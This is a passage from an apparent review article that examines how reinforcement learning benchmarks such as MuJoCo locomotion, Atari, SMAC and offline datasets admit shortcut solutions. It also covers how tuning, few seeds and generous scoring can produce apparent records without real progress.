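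Recht was blunter in a blog post, writing that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences should stop using results on them to decide which papers to accept. He said they are easy partly because the simulator smooths out the contact between foot and ground to save computing time. That contact is much of what makes walking hard for a real robot. He showed four humanoid gaits that scored above 6,000, none of which looked realistic.

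### Points for not falling over

A high return on these tasks does not always mean that the robot walks. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid all pay a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. On Humanoid the bonus is 5 points. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a humanoid that stands still throughout earns

$$1{,}000 \times 5 = 5{,}000,$$

minus a small charge for the effort of its motors. If it topples forward at the very end, it can finish above 5,000.

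Gu and colleagues counted a score of 2,500 on Humanoid as success, but a robot can reach that by staying upright for 500 steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280, only 280 points more than a robot gets for standing still. They watched their policies to confirm that the robot walked, but a reader can't tell this from the score alone. Mania and colleagues considered neither score meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000.

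The bonus also makes policies look more alike than they are. On Humanoid, Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policy scored 6,440 and their radial-basis policy scored 6,849, a difference of 6%. If both robots stayed up for the whole episode, 5,000 points of each score came from the bonus. Without those points, the scores are 1,440 and 1,849, a difference of 28%.

Because of the bonus, ARS kept getting stuck on policies that stood still for 1,000 steps, since almost any small change to such a policy makes the robot fall and lose points. Gradient methods are less likely to get stuck there because they add noise to every action, which keeps the robot moving. Mania and colleagues therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scoring. This was a reasonable fix, but it means that ARS learned from a different reward than the methods it was compared with, and that its designers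 knew what kind of bad solution to expect.

### A second test of linear policies

The results for ARS could have depended on its particular additions. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, tested three older evolution strategies, which draw a batch of weight vectors around a central guess, score each one, and move the centre towards the best. They too removed the survival bonus during training. For comparison, they ran PPO and SAC with their usual networks and with linear policies, five times each.

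With the same number of steps, the best evolution strategy averaged 315 on Swimmer, against 62 for PPO and 50 for SAC with full networks. On HalfCheetah it averaged 4,873, above PPO's 2,566 but far below SAC's 14,662. It matched PPO on Hopper and scored below both PPO and SAC on Walker2d. The simplest strategy, which adapts only how far from the centre it samples, did about as well as the more complex ones.

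PPO and SAC mostly failed to train linear policies. SAC's score on Ant dropped from 6,372 to −28 with a linear policy. Wong and colleagues concluded that gradient methods are often ineffective at training such simple policies and that the benchmarks may be too easy. Their conclusion about gradient methods doesn't hold in general, because Rajeswaran and colleagues had already trained good linear policies with one. Even in the newer experiments, PPO scored higher on Ant with a linear policy (4,467) than with its usual network (2,904).

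On Humanoid, PPO averaged 2,490 with its network and 3,561 with a linear policy, while the evolution strategies averaged about 830. Standing still would have earned more than any of these, and only SAC, with 7,282, clearly did better than that. In several longer runs, an evolution strategy found a linear policy that scored about 8,000, but the fastest of these runs took 50 million steps to pass 6,000, whereas SAC's fastest took one million.

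### Without observations

Unlike linear policies, the open-loop baseline of Raffin and colleagues, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, does not react to what the robot is doing. It moves each joint's target position along a sine wave. The wave's phase advances at one speed, $\omega_{\text{swing}}$, while the sine is positive, and at another, $\omega_{\text{stance}}$, for the rest of the cycle. The names come from walking, in which a leg swings forward at one speed and pushes back against the ground at another. All the joints share the same two speeds, which keeps the number of adjustable values to about a dozen. An optimiser chooses these values by trying batches of them and comparing the returns.

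On Swimmer, the policy makes both joints follow sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, with the second joint a twentieth of a cycle behind the first. It has only two numbers to tune, the frequency and the shift. Policies of this form averaged a score of 356. When Raffin and colleagues removed the shift, so that both joints moved together, the score fell to −119.

They ran every method ten times on five tasks. The table gives average returns after one million steps, and also after three million for the oscillators.

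| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3 million steps | ARS | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |

Raffin and colleagues judged the oscillators comparable to PPO and clearly weaker than SAC, and the table supports this overall. PPO has identical scores and margins of error on Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

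The survival bonus makes some of these results less impressive. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant give one point per step, so a robot that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000. On Hopper and Ant, the oscillators scored only about 240 more than this after a million steps, and PPO's 796 on Ant is worse than standing still. The results on HalfCheetah and Swimmer are stronger evidence because those tasks have no survival bonus.

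Scores on Swimmer can also depend heavily on one setting, the discount factor $\gamma$. PPO scored 334 in Raffin and colleagues' experiments but only 62 in Wong and colleagues'. Most learning methods discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Wong and colleagues used the common value of 0.99 for PPO, at which a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Raffin and colleagues followed earlier work on Swimmer and used 0.9999, at which the same reward keeps 95% of its value. This difference probably explains most of the gap. A method may therefore score badly on Swimmer because it discounts late rewards too heavily, even if swimming isn't hard.

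### How open is the loop?

The oscillators produce target positions, but the simulated motors need torques. A conventional controller converts one into the other at every step:

$$\tau_i = k_p\,(q_i^{\text{target}} - q_i) - k_d\,\dot{q}_i.$$

The controller measures the joint's actual position $q_i$ and speed $\dot{q}_i$, pulls the joint towards its target and damps the movement. The system as a whole therefore uses feedback, even though the policy ignores its observations. Raffin and colleagues treat the controller as part of the environment, arguing that real robots usually accept position commands. They suggest that extra sine waves could replace it, since the torques it produces look periodic, but they did not test this. The standard MuJoCo tasks expect torques, so PPO and SAC had to learn to produce them without the controller.

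The controller receives information only about individual joints, not about whether the robot is leaning, how fast it is moving or whether it is about to fall. So the scores still show that a robot can make progress on these tasks without any information about its balance. That is surprising for Hopper and Walker2d, which one would expect to need balance.

The sine waves also build knowledge of walking into the policy, because they give it repeating joint movements, a shared rhythm and separate speeds for swing and stance. The range of frequencies to search and the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ also varied between robots. This is sensible engineering, and Raffin and colleagues argue openly for using such knowledge, but the result doesn't show how easily a method without it would find a gait. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that learn a fixed sequence of actions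 directly and outperformed existing baselines on a pendulum task and two MuJoCo tasks. This suggests that open-loop control of these robots can work without a built-in rhythm.

Raffin and colleagues also tried the oscillators on a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and its legs. Both the oscillators and SAC trained in simulation for a million steps, and this time both gave position commands. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 and the oscillators 0.36, averaged over ten test runs. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow.

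The experiment shows that the simulator's score ranked the two policies in the wrong order for their intended job. It does not show that SAC cannot control such a robot, because the researchers deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as randomising the simulator during training. The oscillators cannot recover from a fall, and in simulation their scores dropped when random pushes disturbed the robot. The paper later won an award for empirical resourcefulness, as Raffin and colleagues note on its web page.

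### Simple to write down, slow to find

Linear policies on all six robots reach scores once regarded as achievements of deep learning, so a record at that level is poor evidence for a new network architecture. Higher scores can still distinguish between methods. On HalfCheetah, the best linear policy that Mania and colleagues found scored 6,722, less than half of SAC's score in Wong and colleagues' experiments, although the versions of the task differ slightly.

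Finding these policies took a lot of training. Even with well-chosen settings, ARS needed about 2,000 episodes on Hopper, 20,800 on Ant and 142,600 on Humanoid to reach its targets. On CartPole, by comparison, about 33 random guesses are enough. A linear policy for Hopper has only 33 weights, so its size doesn't explain the long search. The high failure rate on Walker2d also suggests that the search can easily get stuck. A method that reliably finds a good gait in far fewer steps would be a real improvement, even if a small matrix is enough to produce that gait.

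Swimmer is the exception, since ARS reached its target there in 100 episodes and a policy described by two well-chosen numbers scores 356. None of these studies measured how often a policy drawn entirely at random would do well on any of the robots, so they don't show whether random weight guessing would solve Swimmer too.

### The tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the same robots to support new methods. *SAC Flow* (2025) describes six of the tasks as "a standard measure of performance" for methods that learn from scratch. *CFG-Policy* (October 2026) reports results on five of them, with five runs each. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) calls Swimmer and Hopper "simpler environments". Its new method performed about as well as the older one it modifies on those two, and better only on the other robots.

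Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, compared a new method with PPO. On Swimmer, the new method scored 111, about double PPO's 54 but far below the 366 of a linear policy in 2017 or the 356 of two sine waves. The gain therefore looks more like a small recovery from a bad result. Their broader claim rests on an average over several tasks, but Swimmer is weak support for either method when both score so far below a simple policy.

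Averaging can also hide the problem. *ANO* (2026) includes Swimmer among six robots and divides each score by that of an expert policy trained with TD3, another deep method. A score of 1 then means "as good as TD3", but a reader could easily take it to mean "good". The scale doesn't show what a linear policy or a pair of sine waves would have scored.

Other recent papers rely less on the old robots. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses them for 7 of its 57 tasks and runs each task with ten seeds. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses newer collections, including models of two commercial humanoid robots that must follow joystick commands on flat and rough ground. An open-loop policy cannot do this because it never observes the joystick. A linear policy could be tested on these tasks,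 and training one on the older robots took minutes.

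## Are Atari games, team games and offline datasets open to the same shortcuts?

The tasks so far give the policy anywhere from a few numbers to a few hundred to observe. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and in a simulated battle dozens of soldiers may each follow their own policy. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a recording of what others did, without acting itself. Many of these more complicated tasks still allow shortcuts, because Atari games repeat themselves exactly, some team battles nearly do, and recorded data often contain little except good behaviour for the learner to copy.

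### Holding the joystick still

Bellemare and colleagues compared five learning agents with three baselines on 55 Atari games. The agents shared a learning rule but used different descriptions of the game, four taken from the screen and one from the console's memory. The baselines were a random-action policy, the best constant policy, and a "perturbed" constant policy, which repeats one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A baseline had the top score in 15 games, with the constant policy leading in nine, the perturbed one in four and the random one in two.

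| Game | Random | Constant | Perturbed | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 245 | 271 | 250 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 | 8,804 |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 540 | 907 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,459 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 488 | 0 | 578 | 19,544 |

In Tennis, the best constant action is to do nothing. The agent never serves, so it never loses a point, and its score of zero beats every learning agent's. Doing nothing also scores best in Double Dunk and Journey Escape.

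Poor settings are unlikely to explain why a baseline won on Freeway, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, because these were among the five games on which the researchers had tuned their learners. The comparison does favour the baselines a little, because the constant and perturbed scores are the best of 18 candidates, picked separately for each game.

These results reflect the weakness of the 2012 learners more than the ease of the games. DQN later scored about 32 in Freeway and 673 in Space Invaders, though with more training and a different scoring procedure. A search algorithm in the original study, which could try out moves on a copy of the game before choosing one, reached 2,718 in Space Invaders. A fixed joystick scores far less, but its result does show that a score of 250 in Space Invaders was no evidence of learning.

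The learners beat the baselines in the other 40 games, some by a wide margin. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, neither made meaningful progress. The best learner averaged 10.7 points and the best baseline 0.3.

### Memorising the game

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment started every game in the same state, so the same joystick inputs always produced the same game, frame for frame. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen. A fixed sequence of pushes fails on CartPole because the starting positions differ slightly and those differences grow.

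*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm built to do this, called the Brute. It stores all the games it has played as a tree, which branches wherever two games diverged. Because the games are deterministic, following a branch once is enough to know exactly what it scores. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the path with the highest total, then replays that path, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It treats two situations as the same only if their entire histories match, so nothing it learns in one game carries over to a slightly different one.

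To defeat memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. If the agent chooses action *a* at time *t*, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed one frame earlier. They set the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25. A new action then arrives on time in three cases out of four, and the average delay is $0.25/0.75$, or a third of a frame. A player who watches the screen will hardly notice. For a memorised sequence, the delays add up: if it changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%.

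They trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding sticky actions made the Brute's scores collapse but barely changed DQN's. In an earlier trial with a different scoring procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

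The Brute did poorly on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Freeway even when the games were fully predictable. Freeway is the oddest case, because repeating a single action earns 21 points there. The Brute could have played that sequence, but it searches by changing a few actions at a time and evidently did not find it in 50 million frames.

DQN's steady scores show that it can learn to cope with sticky actions when it trains with them, but not that policies trained on the predictable games were reacting to the screen. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, gives some reason to doubt that they were. Controllers evolved in the predictable games did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness, while controllers evolved with randomness held up better.

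Other remedies are weaker or more disruptive. Many researchers begin each game with a random number of frames in which the agent does nothing. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives up to 30 do-nothing actions as the default in most software. The game is still predictable after that, so an agent that memorises needs at most 31 action sequences instead of one. Replacing some actions with random ones defeats memorisation but can also ruin a good player's game. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can be fatal. With sticky actions, a careful player can avoid this by releasing the joystick before reaching the edge.

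Not all Atari studies use sticky actions. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) switched them off because its experiments needed predictable returns, so its scores can't show that an agent would cope with a small disturbance. *Frog Soup* (2025) used a simple search to explore a predictable version of Frogger, and estimated that a naive policy could score between 32 and 36. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) kept sticky actions on for all 57 of its games. It also let the agent use all 18 joystick inputs, and notes that most studies with sticky actions offer only the inputs that matter in each game, which should make the task easier. *STORI* (2025) modifies several Atari games so that experimenters can control different kinds of randomness separately.

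### Fighting by the clock

In cooperative multi-agent learning, several agents with separate observations share one reward. The best-known benchmark is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent commands one unit, sees only its surroundings, and fights an army run by the game's built-in program. Such problems are very hard in principle, because each agent must infer what it cannot see and what its teammates will do. By 2022, the best methods were winning almost every battle in most scenarios.

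Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested in *SMACv2* whether the agents needed to observe the battle. They used two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX, to train open-loop policies, in which each agent received only the time step and its own identification number during a battle. The training algorithm could still use the full state of the battle.

On four of the highlighted maps, the open-loop policies trained with MAPPO won as often as policies with full observations. On others, such as a battle of 27 marines against 30, they won less often but still did well. QMIX found good open-loop policies on some maps where MAPPO failed. Both methods failed on only four of the 14 maps. On one of these, six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers, and on another, five marines fight six.

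This worked because every battle on a given map began with the same units in the same places, so a good plan led to much the same fight each time. A second test supports that explanation. QMIX learns a function that estimates future reward. Ellis and colleagues hid all of the function's inputs and tried to predict its output from the time step alone. The error was below 10% in all but two of the scenarios they tested, which suggests that the estimated future reward at a given time step varied little between battles.

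SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, draws each team's units at random before every episode. It also randomises the starting positions, so that either the two armies mirror each other or the enemy surrounds the agents' team. Each type of unit has its own sight and attack range. An open-loop policy could not learn to fight well on any of the new maps. This test is a little weaker than the one on the old maps, because it used only MAPPO, and QMIX had sometimes succeeded on the old maps where MAPPO failed. The new maps are also harder for ordinary policies, which won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23.

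Random starts force agents to use what they see, but don't force them to rely on each other, because each may still see everything it needs. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. Both methods did far worse when the other agents could never see that enemy than when they always could.

### Do teammates need to see, remember or coordinate?

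Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover other cooperative benchmarks. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97, and agents with no input scored about 9. The agents without input had settled on fixed habits during training, so their teammates could predict their actions without observing them. Replacing two of the four agents with scripted partners cut every team's score to between 4 and 5.

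The researchers then trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, and blind agents failed. The learning method could therefore use observations and memory, but the first version of the game had not required them.

Tessera and colleagues also tried blind agents on MaBrax, where different agents control different parts of one simulated robot. Unlike the oscillators that moved similar robots, these agents had no time signal. Without memory, they could only draw their actions from the same distribution at every step. They still earned substantial returns on some robots, though survival bonuses may explain part of these returns.

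A larger audit followed. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents on 37 scenarios, ten times each, with and without memory. For each pair of runs they computed

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\text{with memory}) - J(\text{without memory}),$$

where *J* is the average return after training. They counted memory as useful if this difference was reliably above zero and the agent's past helped to predict its actions. A separate test asked whether one agent's private information helped to predict what a teammate would do, beyond what the teammate itself knew.

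| Benchmark | Memory helped | Teammate's information mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Particle environments (MPE) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. Agents can see everything in the five original Overcooked kitchens, where they cook together, so memory could add little there. It helped in half of the other 32 scenarios. The particle environments, in which simple agents move to landmarks or pass messages, were the least open to shortcuts. They were the only family in which every scenario passed both of these tests and two further tests for coordinated action.

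An agent can also fail to benefit from memory because its learning method uses memory poorly. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents with and without memory tied at it, and the 2025 paper took this as a sign that the game can be solved without memory. The 2026 audit instead attributes the tie to learning methods that failed to make good use of memory. The audit's explanation seems safer, since a tie doesn't show that either agent plays as well as possible.

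The results for SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, seem to conflict with those of Ellis and colleagues. Memory helps on all nine of the original maps in SMAX, even though Ellis and colleagues found that a policy can win using only the time step. Memory may help because it lets an agent that isn't told the time count steps and follow a fixed plan. The two simulators also differ, so the maps may not be equally predictable in both.

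Scores can mislead about cooperation in other ways. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out that researchers call a task cooperative whenever its agents share a reward, even if each agent could do its part alone. Overcooked was a popular test of whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that most failures in Overcooked came from situations the agents had not met in training. Adding such situations to the training largely solved the problem, so they judged the benchmark unsuitable for its purpose and built a new one with hidden information.

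The original SMAC remains in use, often beside a harder version. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a standard testbed and reports results on both SMAC and SMACv2. *MARPO* (2025) acknowledges that SMAC's lack of varied opponents leads to overfitting, but still tests its method on the original as well as on SMAC-Hard, where the enemy switches between strategies.

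### Learning from records with the wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of observations, actions and rewards, without interacting with the environment. This is useful where experiments are expensive or dangerous. The simplest baseline is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Specialised algorithms are supposed to do better by using the rewards to pick out the best parts of the data.

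Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared five such algorithms with imitation. On 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm opens drawers or pushes objects, imitation often had the higher success rate, even though the algorithms had the true rewards. The way the researchers made the data probably helped imitation. Each dataset held 10 runs of a competent scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise added. A network that learns the average action for each situation cancels much of the noise and recovers the script. Li and colleagues did not aim to rank the methods, and they refer readers to other studies on when offline algorithms are worth using.

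In their main experiment, they replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards with their signs reversed, so that good behaviour looked bad. They trained about 16,000 agents and scored them with the true reward. On several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on wrong rewards beat both imitation and the policy that had produced the data. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

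Part of the explanation lies in the algorithms. An offline agent cannot check what happens when it tries something new, so most of these algorithms are *pessimistic*: they assume that anything the data don't cover turns out badly. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le 0.$$

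Here $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the discounted return that policy $\pi$ earns under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost *c* is 1 for any combination of situation and action missing from the data, and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore requires the policy to stay within the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the constraint distinguishes one policy from another.

The data explains the rest. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the dataset contains nothing after a fall. A pessimistic algorithm avoids what the data doesn't cover, and therefore learns to keep the robot upright. In one Hopper dataset, the score is almost proportional to the length of the episode, so staying upright is nearly enough to score well.

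This can work even with reversed rewards. Suppose hopping costs half a point per step, the algorithm assumes a cost of one point per step outside the data, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hopping forever is worth

$$-0.5/(1-0.99) = -50.$$

Falling after ten steps is worth about −95, because almost all of that future lies in states the data doesn't cover, which are valued at −100. The robot therefore does better to keep hopping. This works only if the algorithm doesn't treat a fall as a harmless end to the penalties, so Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of fallen episodes from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained on wrong rewards.

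Expert data produce the same result in another way. If the recordings contain only near-perfect behaviour, an algorithm that stays within them behaves like the expert. On the expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards.

On the other HalfCheetah datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't show how well the agent ran. Some Hopper and Walker2d datasets mix recordings from many policies, which gives an agent several ways to survive, not all of them good. Agents generally needed the true reward to do well on these datasets too. The algorithm also matters. With wrong rewards on Walker2d, the popular algorithm CQL succeeded on the expert data but otherwise failed almost completely.

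For someone who wants a working robot, this robustness is welcome, because good rewards are hard to specify. For someone comparing algorithms it is a problem, since a high score may come from staying close to the data and not from any use of the reward. Li and colleagues therefore suggest training each algorithm on the wrong rewards as well, and estimating a dataset's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\ 0\}},$$

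where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the estimate is 100/20, or 5. If the worst gets nothing, it is 1. With ATAC, one of the pessimistic algorithms, the estimate was infinite for the expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2d, because even the worst of the three agents matched the best return. A top score on those two datasets is therefore no evidence that an algorithm learned anything from the reward.

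## How can a comparison yield a record without an advance?

A paper that proposes a new method usually has a table comparing its scores with those of older methods, with the best score for each task in bold. The bold scores may come from the new idea, but they may also come from better settings, a few lucky runs, a helpful choice of tasks, or a training length that suits one method more than another. This can happen even when the tasks allow no shortcuts and the researchers are honest. A dispute over Atari games, which began in 2019 and was still producing new results in 2026, includes examples of all four of these other causes.

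### Two hours of Atari

In the standard Atari experiment, an agent plays for 200 million frames, about 38 days at normal speed. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent could learn in about 100,000 steps. Each step lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play.

The method, SimPLe, first plays the real game and records what happens. It then trains a neural network to predict the next screen and reward from the last four screens and the chosen action. An ordinary learning algorithm, PPO, practises in this imitation of the game in short stretches of about 50 steps. The improved policy then collects more data from the real game, and the cycle repeats 15 times. In total the agent takes 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones, or about 150 for each real step.

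Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe mainly with Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN. On more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to match SimPLe's score, and in Freeway more than ten times as many. They had spent considerable time on their version of Rainbow and called it "highly tuned", but they had tuned it to do well after a million steps, because few people had tested such methods on so little data.

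In the paper's final tables, SimPLe averages 16.7 on Freeway after 100,000 steps and Rainbow averages 13.0 after a million, so the tenfold claim is correct. But Bellemare and colleagues had already scored 21.0 in this game by repeating a single action. The scoring conditions differ somewhat between the two studies, but both learners seem to have done worse than this fixed strategy. SimPLe's score also depended heavily on luck. Its standard deviation over five runs was 15.7, almost as large as its average. In one failed run, the chicken walked to the second lane and stayed there until cars hit it.

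### Rainbow with different settings

Rainbow stores its real steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that this resembles learning from a model of the game. If a perfect model predicts one step ahead from a situation the agent has met, its prediction is the same as the step already in memory, while an imperfect model adds mistakes. They therefore expected an agent using replay to do at least as well as SimPLe if it could learn as intensively from the same data.

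With its standard settings, Rainbow cannot do that in 100,000 steps. It waits 20,000 steps before it starts learning and then updates its network on every fourth step, which gives

$$\frac{100{,}000 - 20{,}000}{4} = 20{,}000$$

updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues started learning after 1,600 steps and updated on every step, which gives 98,400. They also let each update look 20 steps ahead for rewards instead of three. Their list of settings shows a smaller network and a higher learning rate as well.

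They measured performance with the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}},$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human tester. Their Rainbow scored 27.9 in Freeway, where the human scored 29.6 and random play 0, so its normalised score was 0.94. In Alien, where the human scored over 7,000, it got only 0.07. The median over the 26 games matched SimPLe's after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher after 100,000. By the paper's count, Rainbow won 17 of the 26 games, although the scores in its appendix give 16.

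This new record for learning from little data came from an existing algorithm with a few changed settings. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not tried to find the best settings. A table of results would not show whether the record came from those changes or from a new idea.

This correction also needs qualifying, because van Hasselt and colleagues compared Rainbow with the first version of SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. Rainbow and the improved version each win 13 games, and the later edition of the SimPLe paper describes the two as on a par. Castro's summary that a properly tuned Rainbow was "significantly stronger" therefore applies only to the first version.

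SimPLe still gave the first clear evidence that an agent could learn to play a range of Atari games by practising in a learned model, and that result does not depend on how well Rainbow does. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which try to explain how algorithms behave, and warn against confusing them. SimPLe was a good demonstration, but the comparison with Rainbow was weak evidence that learned models make learning more efficient.

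### Lucky runs and generous scoring

Even two well-tuned methods can rank in the wrong order if each has only a few runs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made this widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. In a continuous-control experiment, they ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that every deep-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only their best runs.

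Henderson and colleagues also found that results can depend heavily on the scale of the rewards and on which implementation of an algorithm a researcher uses. They recommended checking that any new implementation of a baseline matches the results of the original code. Otherwise, a new method may beat only a poor implementation of the baseline.

A standard formula shows how quickly small differences become expensive to confirm. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true difference between two methods is $\Delta$, each method needs about

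$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference equals the standard deviation, 16 runs are enough. A difference half as large needs 64. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that a two-point gain needs about 99 runs per method. Ranking several methods reliably can take even more: Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, put the number at hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and task.

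After SimPLe, researchers tested a series of new methods on the 100,000-step Atari benchmark, most with three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five of these methods 100 times each, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied so much that readers could not tell from the published numbers which method was better. The published order of two versions of Rainbow retuned for little data was probably wrong. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

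The papers also scored their agents in different ways. The usual practice is to average the scores from the end of training, but some researchers reported the highest score an agent reached at any point, which inflates the result. If an agent's true score stayed the same through ten tests and the noise was normally distributed, the best of the ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score.

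CURL, one of the five methods, appeared to beat van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow because of this kind of scoring. When Agarwal and colleagues scored that version in the same generous way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. With the same scoring for both, Rainbow was very probably the better method. Anyone who copied the two published numbers into one table would have reported progress where performance had dropped.

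### A network from 2016

Researchers chose Rainbow as the baseline for the 100,000-step experiments because it was among the best methods at 200 million frames. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that this choice rested on the unexamined assumption that the best method with plenty of data is also the best with little.

Korkmaz tested seven older algorithms on the 100,000-step benchmark. One was the dueling network of 2016, which Rainbow includes as one of its six improvements. The network splits its estimate of an action's value into two parts,

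$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a')\Big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the situation *s* and the bracket measures how much worse action *a* is than the best available action. In many situations the choice of action hardly matters, and the network can then learn the value of the situation without learning it separately for every action.

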